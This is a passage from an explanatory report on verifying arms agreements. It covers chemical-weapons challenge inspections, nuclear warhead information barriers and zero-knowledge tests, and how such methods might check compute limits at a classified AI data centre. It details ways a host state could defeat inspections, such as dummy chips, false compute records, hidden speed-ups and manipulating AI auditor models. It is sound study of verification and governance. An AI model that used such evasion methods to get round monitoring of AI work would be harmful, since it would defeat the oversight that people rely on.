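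The team sends the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its office. The host sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection, and can ask the OPCW to withhold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The final report, due within 30 days, gives the team's factual findings and assesses how much access the host allowed. The council then considers whether the host broke the treaty, and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so.

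### Managed access

The host cannot keep the inspectors out altogether, but it can negotiate what they see inside. Part X requires it to allow as much access as it can, given its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may also protect national security, but it may not use this right to hide a violation.

Some measures hide secrets unrelated to the treaty. Staff can clear sensitive papers from offices before the inspectors come in, and cover displays, stores and equipment. They can also cover the computers, log them off, and switch off instruments that show data. Chemical inspectors lose some evidence this way, but they can still look at tanks and pipes and take samples. Inspectors at an AI site, however, would be there to check the computers themselves.

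The host can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's three lists and their breakdown products. OPCW inspectors identify compounds with a portable instrument, and "blinding" software hides part of its results. At the strictest of five settings, it shows only whether a sample contains something from Schedule 1, the list of chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses. The chemist can't tell which chemical it is, how closely it matches the reference, or whether the instrument is working properly. A newly invented agent would not show up. The experts in Tucker suggested that inspectors instead offer to run the full analysis with the host watching.

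If a site has many sensitive rooms or buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number at random. In the workshop's case, it lets them enter five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory. If one of the 15 contained banned work, the inspectors would have a one-in-three chance of choosing it. If the work needed three rooms, their chance of finding at least one of them would be

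1 − (12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) ≈ 74%.

Random choice works best for things that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers, and works badly in a laboratory, where inspectors have reasons to suspect some rooms more than others. On their way out, the inspectors notice what looks like a high-security area, but the host refuses to show it to them because they did not pick it in the random draw. Several of the experts thought the team should first have walked through the whole building with the doors open, then chosen five rooms to examine closely.

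In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. For example, one inspector might walk through a pilot plant, where a company tries out new processes, and look for weapons work while the rest of the team waits outside. Fewer people then see the secret process, but the team has to rely on one person's judgement.

A host that uses these measures to give less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion in another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The same duty applies to vehicles and containers that inspectors can't fully search. This duty is the main difference between managed access and an ordinary refusal, but the text does not define "reasonable." If the two sides cannot agree, the inspectors have no power to force entry. They can only report what they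 were unable to see and leave the council to judge the host's reasons.

### What happened in practice inspections

Britain began testing these ideas before the treaty existed. It held six practice challenge inspections at government sites over two years, according to a written answer to Parliament, Hansard's *HC Deb 29 November 1990 vol 181 c482W* (1990). The government wanted to see whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting its secrets, particularly at sensitive sites. It presented the results to the negotiators in Geneva in the United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990).

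At the 2002 workshop, John Walker, a British official, summarised the lessons of the British trials. Staff could give inspectors some access to even the most sensitive building if they prepared carefully and limited what the inspectors saw. Hosts did better to look up an answer than to guess, and to be open wherever they had no secret to protect. Hosts who seemed too helpful made the inspectors suspicious. Inspectors could follow paper trails and ask the host to explain anything that did not fit.

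Walker's finding is encouraging for governments that worry about their secrets. It is weaker evidence on whether inspectors would catch a violator, because the hosts in these exercises were not hiding a real weapons programme. According to Tucker, other countries including the United States, India, Pakistan and South Africa also held practice inspections, but all used teams of only about ten people. A large military or industrial site might need many more, and the workshop's fictional inspection used 30.

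Some problems in the exercises had little to do with equipment. In one British trial, the person playing the observer arrived with a list of secrets to uncover. The hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, and the observer then called a press conference to accuse them of concealment. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. The briefings at American military sites were among the worst, because officials tended to make them as uninformative as possible.

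The 84-hour limit also restricts what inspectors can find. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse at most seven samples on site. Analysing samples taken in the last two days might require a longer inspection or another laboratory. The team could read production records and purchase orders, but it had no forensic computing specialists. Tucker reports that the experts did not expect inspectors to find filled munitions, since a violator would probably refuse entry to that building and accept the political damage. They hoped at most for a "whiff of cordite", such as a pattern of discrepancies the host could not explain.

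Governments have also practised managed access for nuclear weapons inspections. The UK government (2010) describes exercises with Norway in December 2008 and June 2009, in which Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain a state without nuclear weapons. British inspectors visited a mock-up of a plant for dismantling warheads. The organisers used a radioactive cobalt-60 source in place of a warhead, according to the UK government (2012). They built the exercises around the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. The exercises tested procedures for uncleared visitors, but the facility contained no real weapon secrets. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2017) states that the United States and Britain also held managed-access exercises during 15 years of joint research.

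*Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes an exercise closer to a challenge inspection. In March 2023, at a former Swiss air-defence site, inspectors practised confirming that a storage site contained no nuclear weapons. Their procedures included measuring radiation to confirm that the objects they selected were not nuclear. The host of such an inspection doesn't need to show anyone a real weapon, and neither does the host of a chemical inspection at a complying site.

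### How American law limits inspectors

Congress added its own conditions when it put the treaty into American law in 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*, the American office responsible for the treaty must authorise every inspection. An FBI agent must accompany every team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. The president can object to individual inspectors, and no court can review his objection. In deciding whether to object, he must give great weight to signs of terrorism or serious crime, or of a risk to the country's security or economic well-being.

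Besides allowing the exclusion of individuals, the 1998 act lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty gives a host no such right, so a president who used this power to block a valid challenge inspection would probably violate the treaty. The power also weakens the American position, because another government could pass a similar law and use it to refuse an American request.

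If a private owner in the United States does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal warrant. Tucker notes that a site with three unwilling owners would need three warrants. In Britain, an official authorisation under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* is enough to give the team its rights of entry. At a laboratory owned by the American government, the president's power to refuse an inspection would be a greater obstacle than the warrant requirement.

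The law also excludes research, personnel and financial data from inspections unless the treaty requires access to them. It forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. This could be a problem if inspectors suspected a new chemical agent. The blinded instrument would not report the agent, so the OPCW would need a more capable laboratory to identify it and would have to use one on American territory.

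### Why has nobody asked for one?

By August 2002 no state had requested a challenge inspection, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2020 article by a law student, Greengarden, still called such a request "uncharted territory". No later request has become public. Governments have preferred milder steps. In October 2021, for example, 45 of them used Article IX to put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

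The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but that cannot fully explain the absence of requests. Syria's armed forces went on using chemical weapons after the country joined the treaty in September 2013. On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, including the Barzah research centre near Damascus. Greengarden argues that if the three governments knew enough to bomb these sites, they knew enough to ask the OPCW to inspect them.

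OPCW inspectors had already been to Barzah. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections there twice a year, with unrestricted access to every building and room. The OPCW notified Syria on 19 January 2017 that the first would begin ten days later. Syria postponed it for security reasons, and the inspectors did not get in until 25 February. They did not see all areas, and the OPCW did not explain why in its report. In the first two inspections, they found no listed chemicals or activities that broke the treaty.

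A challenge inspection with the minimum notice would have required Syria to open the site within five days instead of more than five weeks. Syria could still have moved gas cylinders in that time, though the inspectors could have watched the exits for part of it. Chlorine also has many legal uses, so a stock of it would have proved little unless the inspectors could connect it to the attacks. Greengarden is right that the three governments passed over a tool they had helped create, but an inspection probably would not have settled the matter. The OPCW gained much better access to Syrian sites after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities promised to cooperate.

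The experts at the 2002 workshop mostly blamed politics for the lack of requests for challenge inspections. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal intelligence, and the country it accuses may demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country will claim it has been cleared. In the case the workshop discussed, the inspected country also demands compensation for lost profits and bad publicity. Each year without a request makes the first request look like a more serious accusation. The OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections in 2002, but Tucker treats this as a lesser problem, since members could find the money.

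Fear of a return inspection connects these explanations to the secrecy problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Even a compliant state has a reason not to make challenge inspections routine if it has sensitive sites of its own. The workshop's experts wanted one or two a year, so that a request would no longer seem extraordinary, but they struggled to think of a first case serious enough to justify an inspection without causing too much political damage.

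The Additional Protocol, the stronger set of International Atomic Energy Agency rules that followed the Iraqi case, avoids part of this problem. The agency itself decides to visit, usually on 24 hours' notice, so no government has to accuse another in public. A host can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build nuclear weapons, but the agency must still be able to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The United States kept a national-security exclusion when it accepted these rules. The agency makes such visits every year, but many are to places that states have already declared. Its older power to demand a "special inspection" at a suspected site is closer to a challenge inspection, and it has hardly ever used that either.

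## Can a secret object be checked without being revealed?

Managed access lets a host cover equipment unrelated to the treaty, but it does not help when the secret object is the one inspectors have come to check. The best-studied example is the nuclear warhead. American and Russian treaties have mostly avoided the problem by counting warheads through the missiles and bombers that carry them, according to Yan and Glaser's *Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015). If a treaty limited every warhead, including those in storage, someone would have to confirm that a closed container held a real one, because otherwise a state could hand over dummies for dismantling and keep its weapons.

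### Why the evidence is secret

Plutonium's isotopes, which are forms of the element with different masses, give off gamma rays at different energies. A detector that records these energies can show that a container holds plutonium, but the same recording can reveal the exact mix of isotopes, which the owner may regard as secret. An image made with neutrons could also show a weapon's internal shape.

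The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other states build nuclear weapons, so they could not show this data to most foreign inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has therefore set two requirements for checking plutonium from weapons. Its inspectors must be able to reach credible and independent conclusions, and they must learn nothing about how the weapons are designed or made.

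### Inside an information barrier

An information barrier lets a detector collect the secret data but shows the inspector only a yes or no. In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied from 1996 to 2002 how the agency could check plutonium from weapons programmes. Engineers in the initiative developed a detailed design for AVNG, a detector system with an information barrier. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how it was meant to work.

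The host puts the closed container into a shielded chamber with two kinds of detector. One measures the energies of the gamma rays, which show the mix of isotopes. The other counts neutrons, and the two results together give the mass of plutonium. Shielded cables carry the signals to simple computers in a sealed cabinet. The computers have no hard drives, their software is stored on chips that nobody can rewrite, and they keep the measurements only in memory that is erased when the power is off.

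The computers then compare the measurements with three stored criteria: whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as is typical of weapons material, and whether the mass exceeds an agreed threshold. A one-way link carries the answers to a display, which could be as simple as a green or red light. If anyone breaks into the system during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases the data.

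The designers later used a threshold of 2 kilograms. Suppose a container holds 3 kilograms of plutonium with a ratio of 0.06. The inspector sees a green light and learns only that the mass is above 2 kilograms and the ratio below 0.1. A container with 4 kilograms and a ratio of 0.05 would give the same result.

Inspectors can test the device in an "open mode" on unclassified plutonium, with all the data visible. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode it is in, so it should work the same way on a secret object.

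### Attributes and templates

AVNG checks attributes, meaning general properties a warhead should have. This approach needs no secret reference data, but any large enough lump of the right plutonium would pass, even if it did not come from a warhead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) also points out that attributes which describe real warheads closely may themselves be sensitive.

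A template check instead compares the object's radiation with that of a warhead both sides already accept as genuine. This requires little data; an American system called TRIS uses only 16 numbers, according to Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. TRIS grew out of a system that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers.

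Templates are generally harder to fool, because a fake has to match a particular type of warhead. But the template is secret, so both sides have to protect it between inspections, and they need a genuine warhead to make it from. *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, a conference paper by Yan and Glaser, suggests choosing this "golden warhead" at random from weapons deployed on missiles. A state is unlikely to put dummies on its working missiles, but if the reference were a dummy, every matching dummy would pass.

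### Who can trust the device?

Each side has a reason to distrust the device. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that an inspector could use the electronics to steal secret data, while the host could rig them to make a harmless object look like a warhead. Examining the device afterwards is difficult because the host may not let it leave the site once it has measured a secret object.

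Protection against leaks also makes faults harder to find. American engineers demonstrated two prototypes of such devices in 1999 and 2000, and both had intermittent problems in secure mode that did not occur in open mode. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because the barrier hid diagnostic information from them too. During an inspection, such a fault could look like an attempt to cheat.

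Some designers have tried to make the device simple enough to examine completely. Modern chips have millions of components too small for X-rays to show, so nobody can confirm that a chip has no hidden functions. Some researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose larger parts are easier to check. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues went further and built a device with no digital processor or software, described in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026). It has about 500 common parts, such as resistors and transistors, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal.

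The device sends a beam of neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive in two short time windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons and one in which it absorbs few. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine warhead part, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The odds of such a difference arising by chance are about one in a billion. However, the objects were thin plates, and the team has not yet tested whether the device would detect an object with the right material but the wrong shape. The detector and its power supply also need checking, and the circuit's simplicity does not make that easier.

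Random choice offers protection even if neither side can examine a device completely. The inspectors supply n identical copies, the host takes all but two apart, and the two sides use the remaining pair interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues give the probability that a malicious substitution survives as

p = 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)],

which is about 2% for ten copies and 0.5% for 20. This is the chance that two rigged copies are exactly the two left over. A single rigged copy out of ten would survive 20% of the time, so the formula is too optimistic unless the host would notice one device behaving differently from the other. A device that secretly stored data might show all the right lights.

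### What happened to the Trilateral device

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 with the Russian-built AVNG unfinished. Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) noted that the parties had made no legal commitment to use its results. American and Russian laboratories later completed the AVNG under another agreement and demonstrated it in June 2009 at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre. They ran it in both modes on several kilograms of plutonium, but these were reference materials made for testing.

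Russia had meanwhile avoided the problem by deciding that its Mayak storage site would hold only plutonium it had already converted into unclassified shapes. Inspectors could then measure the plutonium without a barrier, but Yan and Glaser point out that the inspectors could not tell whether it had come from warheads.

### The British and Norwegian experiments

Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway tried to solve the problem of trust by designing an information barrier together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the engineers had to avoid British design secrets. Inspectors first tested two prototypes in the field during the June 2009 exercise.

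*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, reports that engineers took the barrier to Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, in 2012 and tested it on real plutonium in samples of a few hundred grams each. In the laboratory, it could confirm that plutonium was weapons-grade. The team also wrote its software in two programming languages to learn which version would be easier to check. The two governments still called the barrier a research tool and said that several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection.

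Their December 2010 exercise raised questions that even a perfect barrier would not have answered. Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The hosts would not explain how the warhead container was built, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or radiation detector would work on it. Without plans of the building, they could not rule out hidden routes for removing material. They also suspected that the host might be able to fake the measurement.

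Norway and the United Kingdom therefore recommend asking why each fact is secret, because states could share some classified information with each other, such as how they guard a building, while keeping it from the public. The host could then change how it guards the building to compensate for the disclosure.

Human behaviour also caused problems. In the United States and Britain's own warhead dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011, the participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt, according to FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

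### Measuring without recording the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested a different approach in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. If the detector never records the secret, no one has to protect it afterwards.

A game with marbles shows the idea. Alice has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without revealing them. She secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, and counts 100 marbles in each. If Alice's cups held 37 and 30, she could prepare buckets with 63 and 70, but Bob would pair them wrongly half the time and count 93 and 107. Over five rounds, with fresh choices each time, her chance of escaping detection would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015)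 put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%.

Before a warhead inspection, the host privately preloads the detectors with the negative of the expected neutron image. When the inspector puts them behind a genuine warhead, the two images add up to a uniform count. The inspector chooses which detectors go with which object, so a host who brings a fake cannot be sure it will be paired with a faked negative.

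Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, using aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. Their detectors, which had no electronics to tamper with, were seven tubes of gel in which neutrons produce bubbles that a camera can count. The genuine pattern gave about 1,200 bubbles in every tube, apart from random variation. Three altered patterns were easy to detect. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder to detect because a genuine object would give a result that unusual about 1% of the time.

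The team also calculated a cheating host's chances. Suppose the host presents one genuine reference warhead and nine fakes, and each test has a 10% chance of missing a mismatch. The host escapes if the inspector happens to give the reference the right detectors, or if the test misses the error:

1/10 + (9/10 × 1/10) = 19%.

Repeated tests would reduce this, but a group at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues also object that the method still needs a trusted reference warhead at every inspection. Without one, the method would show only that the objects are identical, and they could all be empty containers.

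The group also found that the method protects secrets only when the test is carried out correctly. If the object is slightly out of place or the beam runs for too short a time, part of the secret negative becomes visible. Errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. The group suggested shuffling the detectors before counting so that the inspector could not reconstruct an image, though the spread of the counts might still reveal some information.

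No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test on real warheads. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. The United States has measured real weapon parts with its system at Pantex for decades, but it was checking its own property.

### What carries over to computation

The question at the invented AI site, whether any undeclared training run has exceeded 10^26 FLOP, also has a yes-or-no answer. A barrier could in principle provide it from records of the chips' work, with the total number of operations as the attribute. A template would be much less useful, because training runs differ and the two sides would have no "golden" run to compare them with. Joint design and random choice among identical devices would work much as they do for warheads, though Norway and the United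 Kingdom warn that equipment designed without a particular treaty in mind may be hard to use in practice.

Getting reliable data into the barrier would be harder. Plutonium gives off the same gamma rays whatever its owner does, although the owner can try to shield them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing comparable can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system in advance. Counting operations is easier than predicting behaviour, but measurements of power and heat do not distinguish one large run from ten small ones. Logs could distinguish them, but the host's own software writes those logs.

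A warhead is also a single fixed object. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, inspectors under the Trilateral plan would have tested the plutonium, then sealed and monitored it. A data centre's work changes by the hour, so a green light on Monday is no evidence about Tuesday's work. Frequent reports would reveal when the project was busy, but if the device reported only every two months, a 29-day run might finish before the light turned red.

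The device would also have to be more complicated. A circuit of 500 parts can count neutrons, but a device that monitored the work of 100,000 AI chips would probably need modern chips itself, and neither side can examine those completely. It is also unclear whether armed forces would let such devices near their own chips.

A host can copy a computation and repeat parts of it, which is an advantage over warheads. Marleau and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs, which also come from cryptography, can confirm any computation but require a lot of computing. Methods have become much faster since that 2015 paper, but a proof that took even ten times as much computing as the run itself would occupy the whole invented site for about 290 days. Re-running small samples of the work in a secure facility that both sides trust would take less computing.

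## What could inspectors check at a classified AI data centre?

If the government in the example declared its classified site and let the rival's inspectors in, they could easily count chips, trace cables and read electricity meters without learning what the chips were computing. But they would also need to know how the site had used its chips over time, and the records that show this contain most of the site's secrets.

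### A managed-access visit

The visit could follow the managed-access procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host could cover screens, whiteboards and the project names on the racks but, unlike the host at a chemical plant, could not simply log off the computers. No government is known to have tried such a visit at a classified AI site, so the measures in this table are only suggestions.

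| What inspectors need to establish | What it might give away | How the host could protect it |
|---|---|---|
| The number and type of AI chips | Suppliers, and which agency uses which racks | Cover the labels and open only servers that the inspectors choose at random |
| How the chips are connected | How the project divides a model among chips | Let inspectors trace cables between a few randomly chosen groups |
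| How much power the site used | When the project is busy | Install a sealed meter that reports one total a month |
| What the chips did with their time | Model design, training data, users and mission | Re-run random samples on secure computers that report only pass or fail |

Inspectors could verify the chip count by opening a random sample of servers. If each server holds eight chips, the site's 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. Suppose the host had moved 5,000 chips to a secret site and left dummies in their place, in 5% of the servers. Inspectors who opened 59 servers at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. They would also have to walk through every hall to look for undeclared chips. They could compare what they found with the power supply, since another 20,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras to confirm that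 the chips stay in place between visits.

Inspectors can tell from the wiring what a group of chips cannot do. In a large training run, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, whereas a chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links to the outside. A group could still run a finished model, but could not efficiently join a larger training run. A group of 128 would need about 62 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP on its own.

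Inspectors would check the cables and never examine the work, which may protect secrets better than anything else they could offer. The host could move its intelligence analysts' questions onto 500 such groups, or 64,000 chips, and keep everything about those questions secret. The limit might not always work, since researchers are developing training methods that need less communication between chips.

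### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six "layers" and argue that each could verify an agreement on its own if states fully developed it. One uses security features built into the AI chips, which could log what the chips run. Another intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work. A third uses physical signs such as power use to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing the site could have done, and re-runs some of those jobs on secure computers. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

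Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation, but classification would weaken both. An employee who told a foreign inspector about a secret run could go to prison, so the host government would first have to make that disclosure legal. Baker and colleagues have in mind narrow, non-public reports, which a government might tolerate more easily than leaks to the press. Many staff would not know how large a run was, because classified work is split into compartments. Interviews are also less reliable when the people hiding a violation lie well.

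The technical layers could provide stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides have to trust. The record would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, and someone would still have to check it against the declarations.

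### Accounting for chip-time

Compute accounting means showing that a site's declared work uses so much of its chip-time that too little is left for a banned run. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, the data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the other side checks it, and the site then shows that the unverified time would not be enough for a violation.

At the invented site, the host might divide all its work into records of 1,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). If all 100,000 chips worked on the same job, one record would cover about 14 minutes. A training record would contain the model's weights at the start and end, the data and the code. An inference record would contain the model, the users' questions and the answers.

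The host keeps these records and gives the inspectors only a "hash" of each, a short number computed from the record. Any change to a record would change its hash, so the host cannot rewrite one later without the inspectors noticing. Nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash. The hashes for 90 days would fit into about 300 kilobytes.

At the end of the period, the two sides draw a few records at random. The host loads them into a secure cluster, which checks each file against its hash, repeats the work and compares the new result with the recorded one. The inspectors learn only whether the records passed. The Institute for Progress compares such spot checks to tax audits, which deter fraud even though nobody checks every receipt.

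In 90 days the site has 9 million chip-days. A run at the threshold takes about 2.9 million of them, or 32%, and the host would have to cover that time with false records. If a fraction f of the chip-time is false and the inspectors draw n records, the chance that they draw at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.32 and 12 samples, this is

1 − 0.68¹² ≈ 99%.

A secure cluster of 1,000 chips could re-run the 12 records in 12 days, using about 0.13% as much chip-time as the site itself.

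The host could make the run harder to catch by spreading it over a year. It would then use about 8% of the site's chip-time, and the inspectors would need 56 samples to be 99% sure of drawing a false record. If 64,000 of the chips were in groups too isolated for a large training run, the inspectors would have to account for only the other 36,000, and 19 samples would be enough.

Annual checks would come too late, however. Daley points out that detecting a run only after the state has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". If the inspectors drew 12 records every week, they would have a 99% chance of catching the year-long run within five weeks, when it was about a tenth finished. A run that used the whole site for 29 days would show up in the first week.

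### When twelve samples are not enough

The formula works only if the inspectors draw records in proportion to chip-time. If the host listed 1,000 jobs of very different sizes, and one was a false entry covering the banned run, inspectors who drew twelve jobs at random would find it only 1.2% of the time. Records that each cover the same amount of chip-time avoid this problem, provided they cover all the chips all the time, including when the host says the chips were idle or doing ordinary scientific calculations.

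Re-running a false record may also fail to expose it. AI chips do not always give exactly the same result twice, because rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The inspectors would therefore have to accept small mismatches, which a cheater could exploit. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. If a re-run exposed only half of the false records, the inspectors would need 27 samples in 90 days instead of 12.

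A harder problem is a record with a genuine result but the wrong time. The chips in the example reach 40% of their advertised speed. If the host had secretly raised this to 53%, it could finish all the declared work plus a run at the threshold in the same 90 days. Every sample would reproduce correctly, because the host had done the declared work, only faster than it claimed. To catch this, the inspectors would need a good estimate of how fast that work could have run, and Baker and colleagues list making such an estimate as another open problem.

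A violator could also do half the run at the declared site and half at a hidden one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check below the overall limit, for example at half of it, so that two small violations cannot add up to a large one. In the example, this would again raise the number of samples from 12 to 27. Inspectors would also need more samples if the threshold fell. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take up only 3% of the site's time over 90 days, and inspectors would need 141 samples.

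Compute accounting also can't reconstruct how a site used its chips in the past if the site kept no sealed records. In a challenge inspection at an undeclared data centre, inspectors could count the chips and trace the cables, but the host could have falsified its records before they got in.

### How much would the inspectors learn?

A single pass or fail gives inspectors one bit of information. They might need more if the agreement also covered what a model was trained on or how its developers tested it. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes that a language model examine the files and answer the inspectors' questions without showing them the files. The auditing model would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps outsiders from reading the data and can sign a statement of what it ran. Limiting the number of questions caps what an inspector could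 extract at about 80 bits per session.

A leak of 80 bits per session is tiny compared with an AI model. A trillion weights of 16 bits each make 16 trillion bits, so an inspector would need 200 billion sessions to copy them. But the number of bits is a poor measure of the harm if the main secret is a mission or a place. About 43 bits are enough to specify a building's location anywhere on Earth to within ten metres.

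The cap also depends on the environment being secure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, secure environments on AI chips still need research before regulators or treaty bodies could rely on them. The Institute for Progress lists AI inspectors among the promising methods, but warns that the inspected side might prepare material to manipulate them and expects "a constant cat-and-mouse game".

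Daley wants the host of any monitoring system to be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and disclosed, a property he calls filterability. Before a system was adopted, a technical body would test how much the system leaked when inspectors asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data. The leakage measurements Daley cites cover only six narrow tasks, so they do not show how much a rival could learn from years of checks under a treaty. Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to reveal their secrets.

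### Re-running secret work in a shared facility

Compute accounting requires somewhere to re-run the samples. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that would let large amounts of data in but only a little out, such as a verdict, and whose security both sides could confirm. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

Each side would distrust this cluster for the same reasons it would distrust an information barrier for warheads, but the host would have more to lose. A warhead detector measures some properties of a weapon, whereas a single training record can contain all of a model's weights. If one of the 12 samples leaked, the rival might obtain the product of the entire project.

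The location of the cluster determines which side has to trust the other more. If it were in a neutral country, classified files would have to leave the host's territory. If it were inside the classified site, the host could guard the building, cut every outside connection and destroy the computers afterwards. The rival would need some assurance that the host had not altered the computers, which might come from choosing them at random from ordinary stock and watching them through sealed cameras. For its most secret work, a government would probably accept only a cluster inside the classified site.

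*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a verification system for rival states, which engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. The system is meant to work without chips that both sides trust, so its security would rest on repeating calculations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. In principle, each side could supply some of the computers, and a rigged machine would give a different answer from the others. The host would still have to make sure that the rival's machines never left the site or sent anything out.

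American rules allow classified information only on computer systems that officials have approved, so the government could re-run classified work on such a cluster only if they approved it. If the cluster released only a verdict, no foreigner would receive classified information, so approval would depend mainly on whether security officials trusted the equipment. A president could change most of these rules by executive order, but not the law that protects nuclear weapons data.

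The officials would have good reason to be wary. In the early 1980s, Soviet workers helped build a new American embassy in Moscow, partly from concrete sections made off-site. The Americans stopped construction in 1985 after finding listening devices throughout the structure, and later replaced the top floors using American workers and materials. A similar breach at a shared cluster could expose the model itself, not only conversations.

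No state is known to have re-run its classified computing in a facility that a rival helped build. The nearest precedent is probably the AVNG, the plutonium detector from the Trilateral Initiative, but its builders demonstrated it only on reference materials. The AVNG suggests that governments could accept the general idea, but it is weak evidence that they would load a secret AI model into such a facility.

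A host could reduce the risk by allowing re-runs of training on ordinary text and computer code, while keeping military users and their questions on the isolated groups of 128 chips. The weights would still be at risk during a re-run, but the records would reveal little about any mission. Training on intelligence reports would be much harder to fit into this arrangement, because the reports would have to enter the cluster.

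The host might also ask to withhold some of the sampled records. This exemption would have to be very small, because a host that could withhold records covering 8% of its chip-time could hide one run at the threshold every year.

### A proposal for a verifiable data centre

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may not reach an agreement if they cannot verify it. This is a reason to develop the verification equipment before negotiations begin. The Institute for Progress recommends that a consortium led by industry and the American government's AI testing centre build a pilot "fully verifiable data center" to show that the various methods can work together on frontier AI work at a reasonable cost. American intelligence agencies would look for ways to evade the methods. The institute expects a complete prototype to take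 several attempts.

It also proposes a contest in which teams would receive small clusters, such as ones drawing less than a megawatt, and make mock agreements about how to use them. A megawatt would power fewer than 700 of the chips in the example. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken one. The institute concedes that no contest could reproduce what a state's best intelligence officers might try, but the contest would be a more demanding test than letting engineers check their own designs.

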